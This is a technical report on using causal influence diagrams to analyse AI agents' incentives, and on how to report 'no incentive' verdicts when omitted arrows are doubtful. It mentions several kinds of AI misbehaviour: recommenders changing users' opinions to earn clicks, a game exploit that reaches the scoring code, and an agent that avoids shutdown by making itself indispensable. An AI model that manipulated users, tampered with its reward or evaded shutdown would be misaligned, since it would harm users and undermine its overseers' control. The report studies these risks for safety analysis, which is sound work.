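# Reporting "no incentive" results when a causal diagram's missing arrows are in doubt

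## What an incentive diagram says and what a missing arrow asserts

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. Its nodes stand for variables and its arrows for causal effects. One node stands for an agent's decision, and at least one other stands for what the agent maximises. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out which parts of the world an AI system could gain from observing or influencing, sometimes before anyone has built the system. Many of the most useful results are negative. If the graph shows that a content recommender has nothing to gain by changing its users' opinions, its designers have ruled out one source of manipulation without running an experiment.

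A "no incentive" result depends on the arrows that the analyst did not draw. An analyst who leaves out an arrow is claiming that one variable has no direct effect on another. In practice, many such claims are accepted because a designer vouched for them or because nobody thought of a reason to doubt them. When one of these claims is in doubt, it is hard to know what the analyst can responsibly report.

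### Nodes, arrows and policies

Influence diagrams began in decision analysis as a way to help people make choices. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) used them instead to predict the behaviour of machine-learning systems that training has optimised for an objective. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies them to the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

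The decision node, usually written D, stands for the agent's choice. Utility nodes, written U, stand for what the agent maximises, and no arrow leaves them. Every other node is an ordinary variable. Arrows run from cause to effect and never form a loop, so to show something changing over time, an analyst gives it a separate node for each moment. A directed path is a chain of arrows all pointing the same way.

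Arrows into the decision node, called information links, show what the agent observes before it decides. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues use the example of Mr Jones, who is deciding whether to water his lawn. He has read the weather forecast and knows whether the newspaper has come, so both have information links into his decision. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass, but it has no information link into the decision because Mr Jones cannot see tomorrow's weather.

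A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does for each thing it might observe, such as "water if the forecast is dry". An optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility. The analysis concerns optimal policies, which no real system follows exactly. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, concede that assuming optimal behaviour is "almost always unrealistic", but defend the assumption because optimal behaviour is the limit that increasingly intelligent behaviour approaches.

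The same 2019 paper distinguishes a graph from a model. The graph shows only which variables directly affect which. A model adds a set of possible values for each variable and, for every node except the decision, the probability of each value given the values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). One graph is compatible with infinitely many models, and the forecast is excellent in some of them and noise in others. An analyst who has only the graph does not know which model is true. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same situation for learning agents, which have no access to the full model and work from the assumptions that the diagram encodes.

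### Four incentives

The literature defines four incentives, and they come apart even on Mr Jones's lawn.

A variable has *value of information* if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. The forecast and the weather both have it, but the newspaper does not, because its arrival provides no information about the grass.

There is a *response incentive* on a variable if every optimal policy changes its decision in response to some change in that variable. Mr Jones's watering responds to the forecast and, through the forecast, to the weather. Designers want a response incentive on a shutdown button, but generally not on an applicant's race.

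*Value of control* means that the agent could do better if it could set how the variable behaves. Mr Jones would gain from controlling the weather or making the forecast more accurate. The control doesn't have to be feasible, and for this reason Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, objected to using the concept to predict what agents do. For example, a chess program would always gain from its opponent's immediate resignation, whether or not it had any way to bring that about.

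They instead proposed a narrower notion, the *instrumental control incentive*, which they first called a "control incentive". An agent has this incentive on a variable when it can affect its utility by influencing that variable. The grass still qualifies, but the weather no longer does, because watering a lawn does not change the weather.

All four have graphical tests. The first three tests depend partly on which observations would be useful to the agent. The test for instrumental control incentives uses only directed paths, and it is the one to know from the start.

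### The test for an instrumental control incentive

Suppose the agent had two copies of its decision. The first copy acts on the world only through a variable X, and the second acts through every other route. If changing the first copy alone would change the agent's expected utility, there is an instrumental control incentive on X. In the notation of Everitt and colleagues, the incentive exists when, for every optimal policy π*, some alternative decision d gives

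$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid pa^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid pa^D]$$

Here pa^D is what the agent has observed, and U_{X_d} is the utility that would result if X took the value it would have had under decision d while everything else followed the actual decision. Epidemiologists will recognise a natural indirect effect, the part of a treatment's effect that passes through one intermediate variable.

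Koen Holtman gives a numerical example of the definition in a comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, by Armstrong and Gorman (2021). A recommender chooses five posts to show in sequence and tries to maximise clicks, and the user leaves at the first post they don't click. The user clicks a cat post half the time. They click a panda post only 40% of the time at first, but clicking one changes their opinion of pandas, and they then click every later panda post. The averages here are calculated from Holtman's probabilities. Five cat posts earn 0.97 clicks and five panda posts earn 2, so showing pandas is the better of the two policies. If the recommender shows panda posts but the user's opinion stays as the cat posts would have left it, the average falls to 0.66. Most of the recommender's clicks therefore depend on the changed opinion, so there is an instrumental control incentive on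 opinion.

That calculation needed a model. The graphical test does without one:

A diagram with a single decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from D through X to a utility node.

To apply it, start at D and follow the arrowheads. If they lead to X, and from X on to a utility node, the diagram admits the incentive. If either stretch is missing, it does not. (X may also be the utility node itself. Every agent whose decision matters has an instrumental control incentive on its own utility.)

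A diagram *admits* an incentive when at least one way of filling in its numbers produces that incentive. The graph alone cannot establish whether the actual system has the incentive. The *verdict* on a variable is the test's result for it, either "admits" or "admits none".

The test is *sound*, meaning that when the verdict is "admits none", no model compatible with the graph contains the incentive. If no directed path leads from D to X, then X takes the same value whatever the agent decides, so changing the decision cannot affect utility through X. If no directed path leads from X to U, utility is the same whatever value X takes. In either case, the two sides of the formula are equal.

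The test is also *complete*, meaning that when the verdict is "admits", some compatible model contains the incentive. Carey and colleagues prove this by building one. They take the path from D through X to U, let each variable be 0 or 1, and make each variable after D on the path copy the one before it. They fix everything off the path at 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the optimal decision is 1, and giving X the value 0 instead lowers utility from 1 to 0. No valid test based on the graph alone could therefore rule out an incentive that this one admits. To rule it out, an analyst needs either numbers or a justified reason to remove an arrow.

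Everitt and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that graphical criteria can overstate incentives, since a graph may permit an incentive that turns out not to be real. They cited Christopher Meek's result that almost all ways of filling in a graph produce the statistical dependence the graph permits, and they thought it could probably be adapted to incentives. Even then, the result would cover only whether an incentive exists, and a very weak incentive would count. According to the 2021 paper, the criteria do not help in comparing the strength of incentives.

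A verdict of "admits none" also means less than a casual reader may think, because the agent may still change the variable as a side effect. Holtman points out that if every available post changes people's minds, opinions will change however the recommender chooses. Carey and colleagues warn that when two variables move together, one can act as a proxy for the other, and an incentive on either can lead to the same decisions. Armstrong and Gorman go further and argue that an agent can then learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable for which the diagram showed no incentive. These objections hold even when every arrow is right, and they limit what a reader can conclude from a correct verdict.

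### What a missing arrow asserts

In the completeness proof, Carey and colleagues fix every variable off the path at zero. Any arrows into those variables then represent no effect, yet the model is still compatible with the graph. An arrow in an incentive diagram therefore allows an effect of any size, in either direction, but doesn't require one.

In *Causal Inference*, a standard epidemiology textbook, Hernán and Robins (2020) read a drawn arrow slightly more strictly, to mean that there is a direct effect for at least one individual. They read a missing arrow as a much stronger claim, that the first variable has no direct effect on the second "for any individual in the population". In one of their diagrams, smoking causes people to carry cigarette lighters and also causes lung cancer, so lighters and cancer are associated in the data. No arrow runs from the lighter to the cancer, because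 carrying a lighter gives nobody cancer. Few people would dispute this, but it is still a strong claim, and it comes from background knowledge, since the association alone would suggest the opposite.

The soundness proof includes a step where X "takes the same value whatever the agent decides", and this must hold under every setting of the background factors that the model leaves out. An effect of the decision on X violates this requirement even if it averages out to nearly zero over a population or occurs only in one unusual group of users. If the arrow is absent for all but a thousand people, the theorem no longer covers the system. Its conclusion might still be roughly right, but showing that takes a different kind of argument.

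For "no incentive" results, drawing an unnecessary arrow is therefore a safer error than omitting a real one. If an analyst draws an arrow where there is no direct effect, the true model is still compatible with the graph, so every finding that the graph admits no incentive still holds for the real system. If the analyst omits an arrow where there is a direct effect, the true model is not compatible with the graph, and the guarantee no longer covers the real system.

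An effect is direct relative to the variables on the graph, so a route through a variable missing from the graph counts as a direct arrow between the route's two ends. Holtman notes in the same discussion that a path through a node can always be replaced by a single arrow without changing the model's predictions. An analyst who leaves out an arrow from V to W therefore claims that every route from V to W passes through other nodes on the graph. This rules out routes through a cache, a contractor or a shared database that the analyst has never heard of.

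A missing arrow can support a "no incentive" result if it is a *settled absence*, meaning that it follows from time order, from how the system is built, or from a test. Time order is the easiest case, because nothing affects what came before it. As an example of an absence that follows from how a system is built, Everitt and colleagues discuss a question-answering system called a counterfactual oracle. After each question, a coin toss decides between two modes. In one, people read the answer and the system's reward is zero regardless. In the other, nobody reads the answer, so there is no arrow from the answer to the state of the world, and the system is rewarded for matching the correct answer once that is known. The 2021 paper notes more generally that the method requires known causal relationships, but that these often follow directly from design choices.

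However, a system can allow influences that its design was meant to exclude. The 2019 paper also cites a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in *Super Mario World* makes the game run arbitrary code. Anyone drawing a diagram of an agent playing the game would have left out the arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps score, and would have cited the game's design as the reason.

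A *doubtful arrow* is one that the analyst has left out because of an assurance, a habit or a guess, without establishing that the effect is absent. Calling an arrow doubtful does not imply that the effect probably exists.

### A recommender scored on predicted clicks

A recommender that earns clicks by changing users' opinions is the standard example of an unwanted control incentive. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) use the term "user tampering" for a system manipulating its users' opinions as part of a policy for long-term engagement. In Everitt and colleagues' diagram, the posts influence the user's opinions and the opinions influence clicks, so a directed path runs from the decision through opinion to utility.

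Their remedy is to change the objective. The redesigned recommender is scored on the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. Influenced opinions no longer affect the score, so the incentive on them disappears. In the panda example, this recommender gains nothing from the user's new interest in pandas. Five panda posts score 0.66 predicted clicks and five cat posts score 0.97, so it shows cats.

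The "no incentive" result now depends on the click model. Both papers require that its predictions exclude the effect of changed opinions, and both suggest ways to do this, such as training the model on data in which each user saw only one post. Holtman doubts that real platforms can easily comply. Using one post per user would work but would leave far less data to train on, and it is very hard to tell original opinions from influenced ones when a platform pools clicks from many users over time.

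To bring those doubts into the open, the running example adapts the published diagram and adds the machinery between the user and the click model. The additions are made here and are not in the paper. There are six nodes, in time order:

1. the user's original opinions
2. the posts that the recommender chooses (the decision, D)
3. the user's influenced opinions (O)
4. a log of user behaviour (L)
5. the click model (C), meaning its trained parameters and whatever it knows about the user at the moment of scoring
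6. the score (U)

Five arrows are certain. The posts affect the user's opinions (D→O) and the score (D→U), and the click model affects the score (C→U). Original opinions affect both influenced opinions and the click model. The published diagram also has an information link from the opinion model to the posts, which the adaptation drops because the click model here comes after the posts in time.

Four arrows are doubtful. The system's designers have given a reason to leave each one out, but the analyst has no evidence for these reasons beyond the designers' word.

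| Arrow | What it would mean | The designers' reason for omitting it |
|---|---|---|
| a1: O→L | changed opinions show up in the logged behaviour | the log comes from users who never saw the posts |
| a2: L→C | the log feeds back into the click model | the model is frozen |
| b: O→C | the click model picks up the user's current opinions | the model takes no live user features |
| c: D→L | the choice of posts shapes the log directly | the log comes from users who never saw the posts |

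The arrows a1 and c are left out for the same reason, but one omission can be correct while the other is wrong. If the log does come only from other users, but the logging software keeps entries only for posts that the recommender currently has in circulation, then a1 is absent but c is present, because the recommender's choices determine what the log covers.

Time order would permit six more arrows. The example assumes that the system's design rules out five of them, because the scoring code reads only the posts and the click model's output, the recommender observes nothing before it chooses, and the choice of posts can affect the click model only through the log or through live features about the user. The sixth, from original opinions to the log, may well exist, but it doesn't change any verdict about control because no path from D reaches the user's original opinions.

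If none of the doubtful arrows are drawn, the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on influenced opinions (O), the log (L) or the click model (C), which is the result the designers hoped for. The posts influence O, but no arrow leaves O. No path leads from the posts to L or from L to the score. C affects the score, but no path leads from the posts to C.

There appears to be no published protocol for reporting a "no incentive" result when the missing arrows behind it are in doubt. In 2019 Everitt and colleagues left "more systematic modeling principles" to further work and suggested that, where the structure is uncertain, an analyst can repeat the analysis for several possible structures. More recent papers deal with building diagrams. *A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that turns a causal graph into an influence diagram, but it takes the graph's arrows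 as given. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), language-model agents draft a diagram of their own task and revise it as they act, which may correct a wrong arrow but does not establish how far to trust a missing one.

Epidemiologists and social scientists have faced the same problem with their own diagrams for longer, and their work suggests three practices. An analyst can draw the doubtful arrows and report only the verdicts that still hold. Another option is to leave the arrows out, list each one, and state that the verdict is conditional on their absence. The analyst can also calculate how strong the missing influence would have to be to change the conclusion.

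## What adding an arrow does to each kind of verdict

Drawing every doubtful arrow is cautious only if an extra arrow can never change a verdict from "admits" to "admits none". An extra arrow never does this for instrumental control incentives, but it can for the other three, depending on where it points. The earlier argument that an unnecessary arrow does no harm holds for arrows between variables but not for information links, because an unnecessary information link can change the verdict to "admits none" even when the incentive is real.

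### Control incentives

A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X when a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node. Adding an arrow can create such a path but cannot remove one, so the analyst needs to test only the diagram with every doubtful arrow drawn. If that diagram admits no such incentive on X, neither does any diagram with only some of those arrows. The analyst doesn't have to know which doubtful arrows are real, as long as they include every real arrow missing from the original diagram.

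Doubts about what the agent observes do not affect this test. An information link ends at D, and a path that starts at D cannot return to D without forming a loop, so no information link lies on such a path.

Hidden common causes are often a problem in causal inference, but they are also harmless here. Suppose a news event changes both the users' opinions and their logged behaviour, and the diagram leaves it out. If nothing on the diagram affects the news event, no directed path from the decision can reach it, so adding it creates no new control path. The soundness proof by Everitt and colleagues leads to the same conclusion, because it compares what happens under two decisions with all background factors held fixed, and this comparison works even if those factors are correlated.

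This does not cover a hidden variable that the decision affects. A route through such a variable counts as a direct arrow, so it belongs among the doubtful arrows.

### When an observation is useful

The tests for the other three incentives depend on whether an observation could help the agent, given everything else it observes. They use *d-separation*, a rule for telling from a graph whether one variable could provide information about another when a set Z of variables is already known.

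Information can flow against an arrow as well as along it (wet ground is evidence of rain), so the paths that matter here may follow arrows in either direction. Whether a path is open or blocked depends on how the arrows meet at each variable along it:

- In a chain (A→B→C) or a fork (A←B→C), the path is open at B unless B is in Z.
- In a collider (A→B←C), the path is blocked at B unless B, or something downstream of B, is in Z.

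Two variables are d-separated given Z if every path between them is blocked somewhere. They are then independent given Z in every model compatible with the graph.

Knowing the value of a collider, a common effect of two causes, can connect those causes even when they are otherwise independent. *Bayes-Ball* (Shachter 2013) uses the example of a contest in which two coin flips determine whether the player wins a prize. Suppose the player wins if the coins match. The flips are independent, but someone who knows that the player won and sees heads on one coin can infer that the other also shows heads.

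The contest also shows the rule's limits. If the coins are fair, seeing only one of them gives no information about whether the player will win, even though an arrow connects that coin to the prize. A graph can show only which information "might" be needed, in Shachter's word.

An observation X is *requisite* if d-separation fails between X and the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and all the other observations:

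$$X \not\perp U^D \mid \{D\} \cup Pa^D \setminus \{X\}$$

Here U^D is the set of utility nodes downstream of D, and Pa^D is the set of observations. The formula removes X from the known variables because otherwise X would block its own paths. Everitt and colleagues point out that an earlier published criterion, read literally, has this fault and would overlook useful observations. When an observation is nonrequisite, the agent can do just as well without it in every compatible model.

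Everitt and colleagues gave a procedure for checking this by hand in their 2019 paper. The reader marks D and every observation except X, confirms that some utility node lies downstream of D, and then walks from that utility node against the arrows. At any unmarked node, the walk may turn and follow the arrows instead. A walk going against the arrows stops if it reaches a marked node, but one following the arrows turns around there and goes against them again. X is requisite if some such walk reaches it.

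In the example of Mr Jones's lawn, the walk goes from the grass back to the weather, then forward to the forecast, so the forecast is requisite. Testing the newspaper requires marking the forecast as well as the decision. The walk again goes from the grass to the weather to the forecast, but the marked forecast sends it back to the weather. It never reaches the newspaper, so the newspaper is nonrequisite.

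Deleting every nonrequisite information link produces the diagram's *minimal reduction*. *Evaluating Influence Diagrams using LIMIDs* (Nilsson and Lauritzen, 2013) reports that this reduction is unique and leaves the best achievable utility unchanged.

All these links can be deleted at once, because d-separation does not allow two observations to each be redundant only because of the other. If the two together have an open path to utility, one of them comes last on that path. The rest of the path does not pass through the other observation, so knowing the other does not block it, and the last one is requisite. For example, if a second newspaper reprints the forecast, the reprint is nonrequisite but the original stays requisite.

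### Three more tests

The tests below come from Everitt et al. (2021), who prove that each is sound and complete for diagrams with a single decision.

A diagram admits *value of information* for X if X is requisite once the analyst adds the link X→D. The test applies only if X is not downstream of the decision D.

The test for a *response incentive* on X is whether the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D. Carey and colleagues break this test into three conditions: X affects some observation, that observation is d-connected to utility given the decision and the other observations, and the decision affects utility.

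A diagram admits *value of control* for X if the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to a utility node. The path may go around the decision or through it. If it goes through, control is valuable because it improves the agent's information. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that uses the step count from a fitness tracker to recommend how much a person should eat. Better tracker firmware would benefit the system by making the step count more accurate.

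The 2021 paper's grade-prediction example shows how the verdicts can differ. A university trains a model to predict applicants' grades from their high school and gender. Race affects which high school an applicant attended, the school affects their education, and education affects the grade. The paper assumes gender has no effect on grades. The high school is therefore requisite and gender is not, so the minimal reduction removes the link from gender to the prediction.

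The path from race through high school to the prediction remains, so the diagram admits a response incentive on race but none on gender. It admits no value of information for race, because race adds no information about the grade once the school is known.

A verdict of no response incentive guarantees only that at least one optimal policy does not respond to the variable. Another model that predicts grades equally well might still use gender. Everitt and colleagues describe unfairness with respect to gender as possible in this diagram but not incentivised.

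### Ordinary arrows can only add incentives

An *ordinary arrow* is any arrow that doesn't point into the decision node. Under all of these tests, adding an ordinary arrow can change "admits none" to "admits", but not the reverse. The tests come from the sources, but the argument from them to this result is this report's own.

Adding an ordinary arrow leaves every requisite observation requisite. The arrow doesn't change what the agent observes, so the set of known variables stays the same. Every path that was open also stays open. Its chains and forks still contain no known variable, and each of its colliders is still known or has a known descendant, since a new arrow can't remove descendants. Any utility node that was downstream of the decision remains downstream.

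The minimal reduction then keeps all of its arrows and may gain some, so every directed path in it remains. Response incentives and value of control depend on such paths, so those verdicts still hold. Value of information verdicts also hold, except for variables that the new arrow puts downstream of the decision, which are discussed below.

The earlier argument from compatible models leads to the same result. After the analyst adds an ordinary arrow, the true model still fits the diagram and the agent has the same observations, so its optimal policies and incentives do not change. *Causal DAG Summarization (Full Version)* (Zeng, Markakis and colleagues, 2025) makes the corresponding point about causal graphs in general, provided that the added arrow creates no loop.

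In the grade example, the designers' finding about gender depends on one missing arrow, from gender to grade, whose absence is an assumption about the applicants. If an analyst doubts that assumption and draws the arrow, gender becomes requisite, and the diagram admits all three incentives on it.

Hidden common causes matter for these tests, but not for the control test. If an unrecorded factor H affects both an observation X and the agent's utility U, the fork X←H→U is open, and X may be useful to the agent even though no arrow joins X to anything relevant on the published diagram. The analyst can add H as a new node with its two arrows. These are ordinary arrows, so adding them can also only add incentives.

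### Information links can remove incentives

Nilsson and Lauritzen note that an arrow into an ordinary variable or a utility node represents dependence, while an arrow into a decision represents what the decision maker knows at the time.

Drawing an ordinary arrow therefore weakens an assumption about the world, while drawing an information link lets the agent choose policies that were not available before. Its optimal policies may change, and an observation that every optimal policy relied on may become unnecessary. The argument from compatible models no longer applies in this case.

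Take a diagram with four arrows:

W→X, X→D, W→U, D→U

This diagram is the Mr Jones's lawn example without the newspaper. W is the weather, X the forecast, D the decision to water and U the state of the grass. Mr Jones doesn't observe the weather, so the path X←W→U is open and the forecast is requisite. The diagram admits value of information for the forecast, a response incentive on it (through X→D) and value of control for it (through X→D→U).

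Adding the arrow W→D lets Mr Jones observe the weather itself. The weather is then known, which blocks the path X←W→U. No other path is open, so the forecast becomes nonrequisite. The minimal reduction therefore drops X→D, the only arrow leaving X, and all three incentives on the forecast disappear.

Suppose, for example, that rain and sun are equally likely, the forecast is right 80% of the time, and Mr Jones scores 1 if his watering suits the weather and 0 if it doesn't. He averages 0.5 without any information and 0.8 by following the forecast. If he could control the forecast and make it perfectly accurate, he would average 1. Once he observes the weather itself, he averages 1 without the forecast, so neither seeing the forecast nor improving it gains him anything.

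An analyst who is unsure whether the agent observes W and draws W→D as a precaution will report no incentive on X, and that report is wrong if the agent does not observe W.

Leaving doubtful information links out is no safer. The following diagram starts with no information links at all:

X→W, V→W, V→U, D→U

Let V be a secret digit, X an encryption key and W the encrypted file. The agent makes a guess D, and its score U is 1 if it guesses the secret correctly. W is a collider on the path X→W←V→U, which is blocked because the agent doesn't observe W. The diagram therefore admits no value of information for the key, which is useless to an agent that cannot see the file. If the analyst adds W→D, the agent observes W, which opens the path, and the diagram admits value of information for the key.

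In one model with this incentive, the secret and the key are each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the file is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. An agent that sees only the key or only the file guesses the secret correctly half the time, while an agent that sees both is always right. The value of seeing the key is therefore zero without the information link from the file and 0.5 with it.

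The new link also creates a directed path X→W→D→U, so the diagram admits both value of control and a response incentive for the key. An agent that could fix the key at 0 could read the secret straight from the file. Showing the response incentive requires a different model, because with a fair key the file alone doesn't help and the agent can ignore it. If the key is 0 four times out of five, the best guess is whatever the file shows, so changing the key changes the guess.

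Adding a single information link can change two verdicts on the same variable in opposite directions. Everitt and colleagues consider fixing the grade predictor by removing its access to the applicant's high school. Without that access, the diagram admits value of information for race but no response incentive on it, and with access, the reverse holds. An analyst who is unsure whether the predictor has access to the school therefore can't call either version of the diagram the cautious one.

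| Incentive on X | What the diagram must contain | Adding an ordinary arrow | Adding an information link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive | directed path from D through X to utility | can only add the incentive | no effect |
| Value of information | X requisite once X→D is drawn | can only add it, unless X ends up downstream of D | can add or remove it |
| Response incentive | directed path from X to D in the minimal reduction | can only add it | can add or remove it |
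| Value of control | directed path from X to utility in the minimal reduction | can only add it | can add or remove it |

### Testing every combination of information links

These results lead to a cautious procedure for the three incentives that depend on observations. The procedure is derived here and does not come from the literature.

1. Draw every doubtful ordinary arrow and every suspected hidden common cause.
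2. List the doubtful information links. If there are m of them, make one diagram for each combination of present and absent links, which gives 2^m diagrams.
3. Run the test for X on each diagram.
4. Report that there is no incentive on X only if none of the diagrams admits one. Otherwise, report that the incentive is possible and name the combinations that admit it.

Checking all 2^m diagrams misses no incentive. If the true combination of arrows admits an incentive on X, so does one of these diagrams, the one with exactly the true information links. It also has all the true ordinary arrows, possibly with some extra ones, and extra ordinary arrows cannot remove the incentive.

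With seven doubtful ordinary arrows and three doubtful information links, there are 1,024 possible combinations, but the procedure needs only eight tests. In the recommender example, no information link is in doubt, so a single diagram is enough for all four incentives.

Each test is fast because Shachter's algorithm runs in time proportional to the size of the graph, and one run identifies every variable that could provide useful information. Ten doubtful links would require 1,024 runs, and twenty about a million. A computer can manage either on a diagram of ordinary size, but a reader may struggle to make sense of the output if the verdict changes from case to case.

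Some quick checks can make the full procedure unnecessary. They are also worked out here, and each uses one diagram with every doubtful arrow drawn, including the information links:

- If no directed path leads from X to the decision, there is no response incentive on X in any of the cases.
- If no directed path leads from X to a utility node, there is no value of control for X in any of them.
- Delete the decision node. If X then has no connection, in any direction, to a utility node that was downstream of the decision, there is no value of information for X.

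The first two work because every minimal reduction is part of the fully drawn diagram. The third works because no open path between X and utility can pass through the decision. All three can be inconclusive even when the full procedure would rule out an incentive, in which case the analyst still has to run the 2^m tests.

Drawing suspected leaks in the right place helps keep m small. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system can gain access to a sensitive attribute through unexpected correlations with its observations. If an analyst suspects that a hiring model can infer age from the wording of a CV, the doubtful arrow runs from age to the CV. This is an ordinary arrow, so it is safe to draw. A doubtful information link is appropriate when the agent might observe the variable itself, as in the 2019 paper's example of a poker player who sneaks a look at an opponent's cards.

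### When the arrows do not fit

An analyst who follows the procedure may find that some doubtful arrows cannot all go into one diagram.

The most common obstacle is a loop. In the published recommender diagram, the recommender observes the model of the user's opinions (the click model) before choosing posts. If an analyst keeps that information link and adds the doubtful arrows from the posts to the log and from the log to the click model, the diagram contains a loop, because one node stands for the click model at two different times. The analyst can remove the loop by using two nodes, one for the model before the recommender chooses and one for the model at the moment of scoring. The earlier node has an information link into the decision and an arrow to the later node, and the log affects only the later node.

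Sometimes the analyst knows that two variables are connected but not which affects the other, and data may not settle it. Everitt and colleagues give two diagrams that differ only in the direction of one arrow and produce identical probabilities under every policy, yet only one admits a response incentive on the variable in question. Reversing an arrow removes one arrow and adds another, so the results about added arrows don't apply, and the analyst has to test both directions. More generally, when the doubtful ordinary arrows can't all be added without creating a loop, the analyst can run the procedure on each combination that has no loop but would gain one if any other doubtful arrow were added. The real arrows form no loop, so at least one of those combinations contains them all.

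Another difficulty is that the 2021 paper forbids arrows out of utility nodes. Everitt and colleagues allowed them in 2019 because forbidding them makes some situations awkward to model. An analyst may well want such an arrow, for example if a recommender's score today affects which users it serves tomorrow. To show this influence without an arrow out of the utility node, the analyst can add an ordinary variable for the recorded score, with one arrow to the utility node and another to whatever else the score affects.

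Value of information is the exception, because adding an arrow can make its test inapplicable. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a recommender would gain from observing a user's mood, but suspects that the posts it shows affect mood. Drawing an arrow from posts to mood puts mood downstream of the decision. The test requires adding a link from mood to the decision, which would now create a loop. The test's failure to apply doesn't show that the information has no value. The user's mood before the posts may still be well worth knowing, and the analyst can test this by splitting mood into "before" and "after" nodes.

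### Incentives that designers want

So far, "admits none" has been the welcome verdict, but for some variables, such as a shutdown button, the designers hope for "admits". Adding a doubtful arrow can create that reassuring verdict, so the cautious choice is to leave the arrow out.

Suppose the designers say the system loses reward if it ignores the shutdown signal, but nobody has checked the code, so the arrow from the signal to utility is in doubt. If the system observes the signal and the signal has no other connection to its utility, the diagram admits a response incentive on the signal only if the arrow is drawn, because the arrow makes the signal requisite. An analyst who drew the arrow by default would be treating an unverified penalty as a safety feature.

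Adding an information link can also remove a response incentive. Let W be a fault in the system's behaviour, let X be a shutdown signal that operators send when they notice the fault, and suppose that the system's utility depends on whether it stops when there is a fault. The arrows are the same as in the weather example, and the diagram admits a response incentive on the signal. If the system can also observe the fault directly, the signal becomes redundant and the incentive disappears. At least one optimal policy then ignores the signal and relies on the system's own observation of the fault. Penalising the system for ignoring the signal adds an arrow from X to utility, and the diagram again admits the incentive.

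To check for a wanted incentive, the analyst leaves out all doubtful ordinary arrows, tests every combination of doubtful information links, and reports "admits" only if every combination admits the incentive. This follows from the earlier argument in reverse.

Even when no arrows are in doubt, "admits" shows only that the incentive is possible. The penalty for ignoring the signal, for example, might be too small to change any optimal policy. *Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, acknowledges that graphical analysis can determine only whether there is an incentive to respond at all, and leaves the question of when an agent will respond appropriately to further work. Hurrying to finish the task because of the signal would count as a response, even if it is not an appropriate one.

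Obedience would not be enough either. *Human Control* (2023) describes an agent that obeys every shutdown instruction but avoids receiving one by making itself indispensable to the person who would give it.

When designers want an incentive to be present, a finding that the diagram rules it out is firmer than a finding that the diagram admits it. Suppose a diagram admits no response incentive on the shutdown signal with every doubtful ordinary arrow drawn and under every combination of doubtful information links. Then at least one optimal policy ignores the signal, whichever of the doubtful arrows turn out to exist. The designers have found this flaw before building anything. To show that the system does respond, they would need a quantitative model or tests of the system itself.

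## Drawing questionable arrows by default

When designers hope to find no incentive, the cautious choice is to draw every doubtful ordinary arrow. Epidemiologists have a similar rule for their causal diagrams, which they call directed acyclic graphs. These diagrams have no decision or utility nodes. Researchers use them to decide which variables a study must adjust for to estimate the effect of an exposure, such as heavy drinking, on an outcome, such as early death.

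A missing arrow can bias a study of whether heavy drinking shortens lives. Suppose poverty leads some people to drink heavily and also shortens lives in other ways. Poverty is then a *confounder*, a common cause of the exposure and the outcome, and researchers who ignore it will attribute to alcohol some of the deaths that poverty caused. If they leave out the arrow from poverty to death, their diagram no longer shows poverty as a common cause, so it gives them no reason to adjust for it.

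### What researchers draw in practice

Tennant, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders*, reviewed how health researchers use causal diagrams. They searched four databases for studies published from 1999 to 2017 that mentioned these diagrams in the title, abstract or keywords, or that cited DAGitty, a program for drawing them. They found 234 articles that reported using a diagram, but only 144 made one available. They counted the nodes and arrows in the largest diagram from each of the 144.

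The median diagram had 12 nodes and 29 arrows. Saturation, the share of possible arrows that a diagram contains, ranged from 12% to 100%, with a median of 46%. Only four diagrams were saturated. Twelve nodes form 66 pairs, so a diagram with 12 nodes and 29 arrows has 37 missing arrows, each of which is a claim of no direct effect.

The articles offered little support for these claims. Eight of the 144 cited evidence about particular arrows, all to justify arrows they had drawn. None reported checking its diagram against data, although such a check can sometimes expose a wrongly omitted arrow. The sample over-represents DAGitty users, and Tennant and colleagues warn against treating it as typical of all health studies that use diagrams.

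They recommend reversing the burden of proof: "Arcs should generally be assumed to exist between any two variables." Because a missing arrow is the stronger claim, researchers should justify the arrows they leave out, ideally with theory or evidence.

Tennant and colleagues suggest two reasons why researchers tend to leave questionable arrows out. One is a cultural aversion to declaring a possible cause in observational data without strong theory or definitive evidence. Researchers who share this aversion may think it more cautious to omit an arrow than to draw one. The habit could easily carry over to diagrams of AI systems, where an arrow from a recommender's posts to its click model may look like an accusation against the engineers.

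The other reason is that extra arrows clutter the diagram. The reviewers miscounted the nodes or arrows in 56 of the 144 diagrams on their first pass, and each additional arrow raised the error rate by about 1.6 percentage points. They made errors in 30% of the diagrams whose arrows all ran from left to right or from top to bottom and 41% of those with no consistent direction, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

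### Starting with every arrow and removing some

One way to follow the recommendation is to start with a saturated diagram and delete arrows. *Evidence synthesis for constructing directed acyclic graphs (ESC-DAGs)* (Ferguson, McCann and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a protocol for researchers reviewing the literature on a question.

The reviewer first draws a diagram of each study's conclusions and joins every pair of variables. The reviewer then checks each arrow in both directions. The cause must come before the effect, and the effect must be plausible. The reviewer also looks for a theory that supports the arrow, but doesn't delete it for lack of one, since an effect can exist before anyone has a theory of it. Finally, the reviewer imagines everyone in the study having one value of the cause, then everyone having another, and asks whether the average outcome would differ. The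 reviewer combines the remaining arrows from all the studies into a single diagram and records the reasoning in a decision log.

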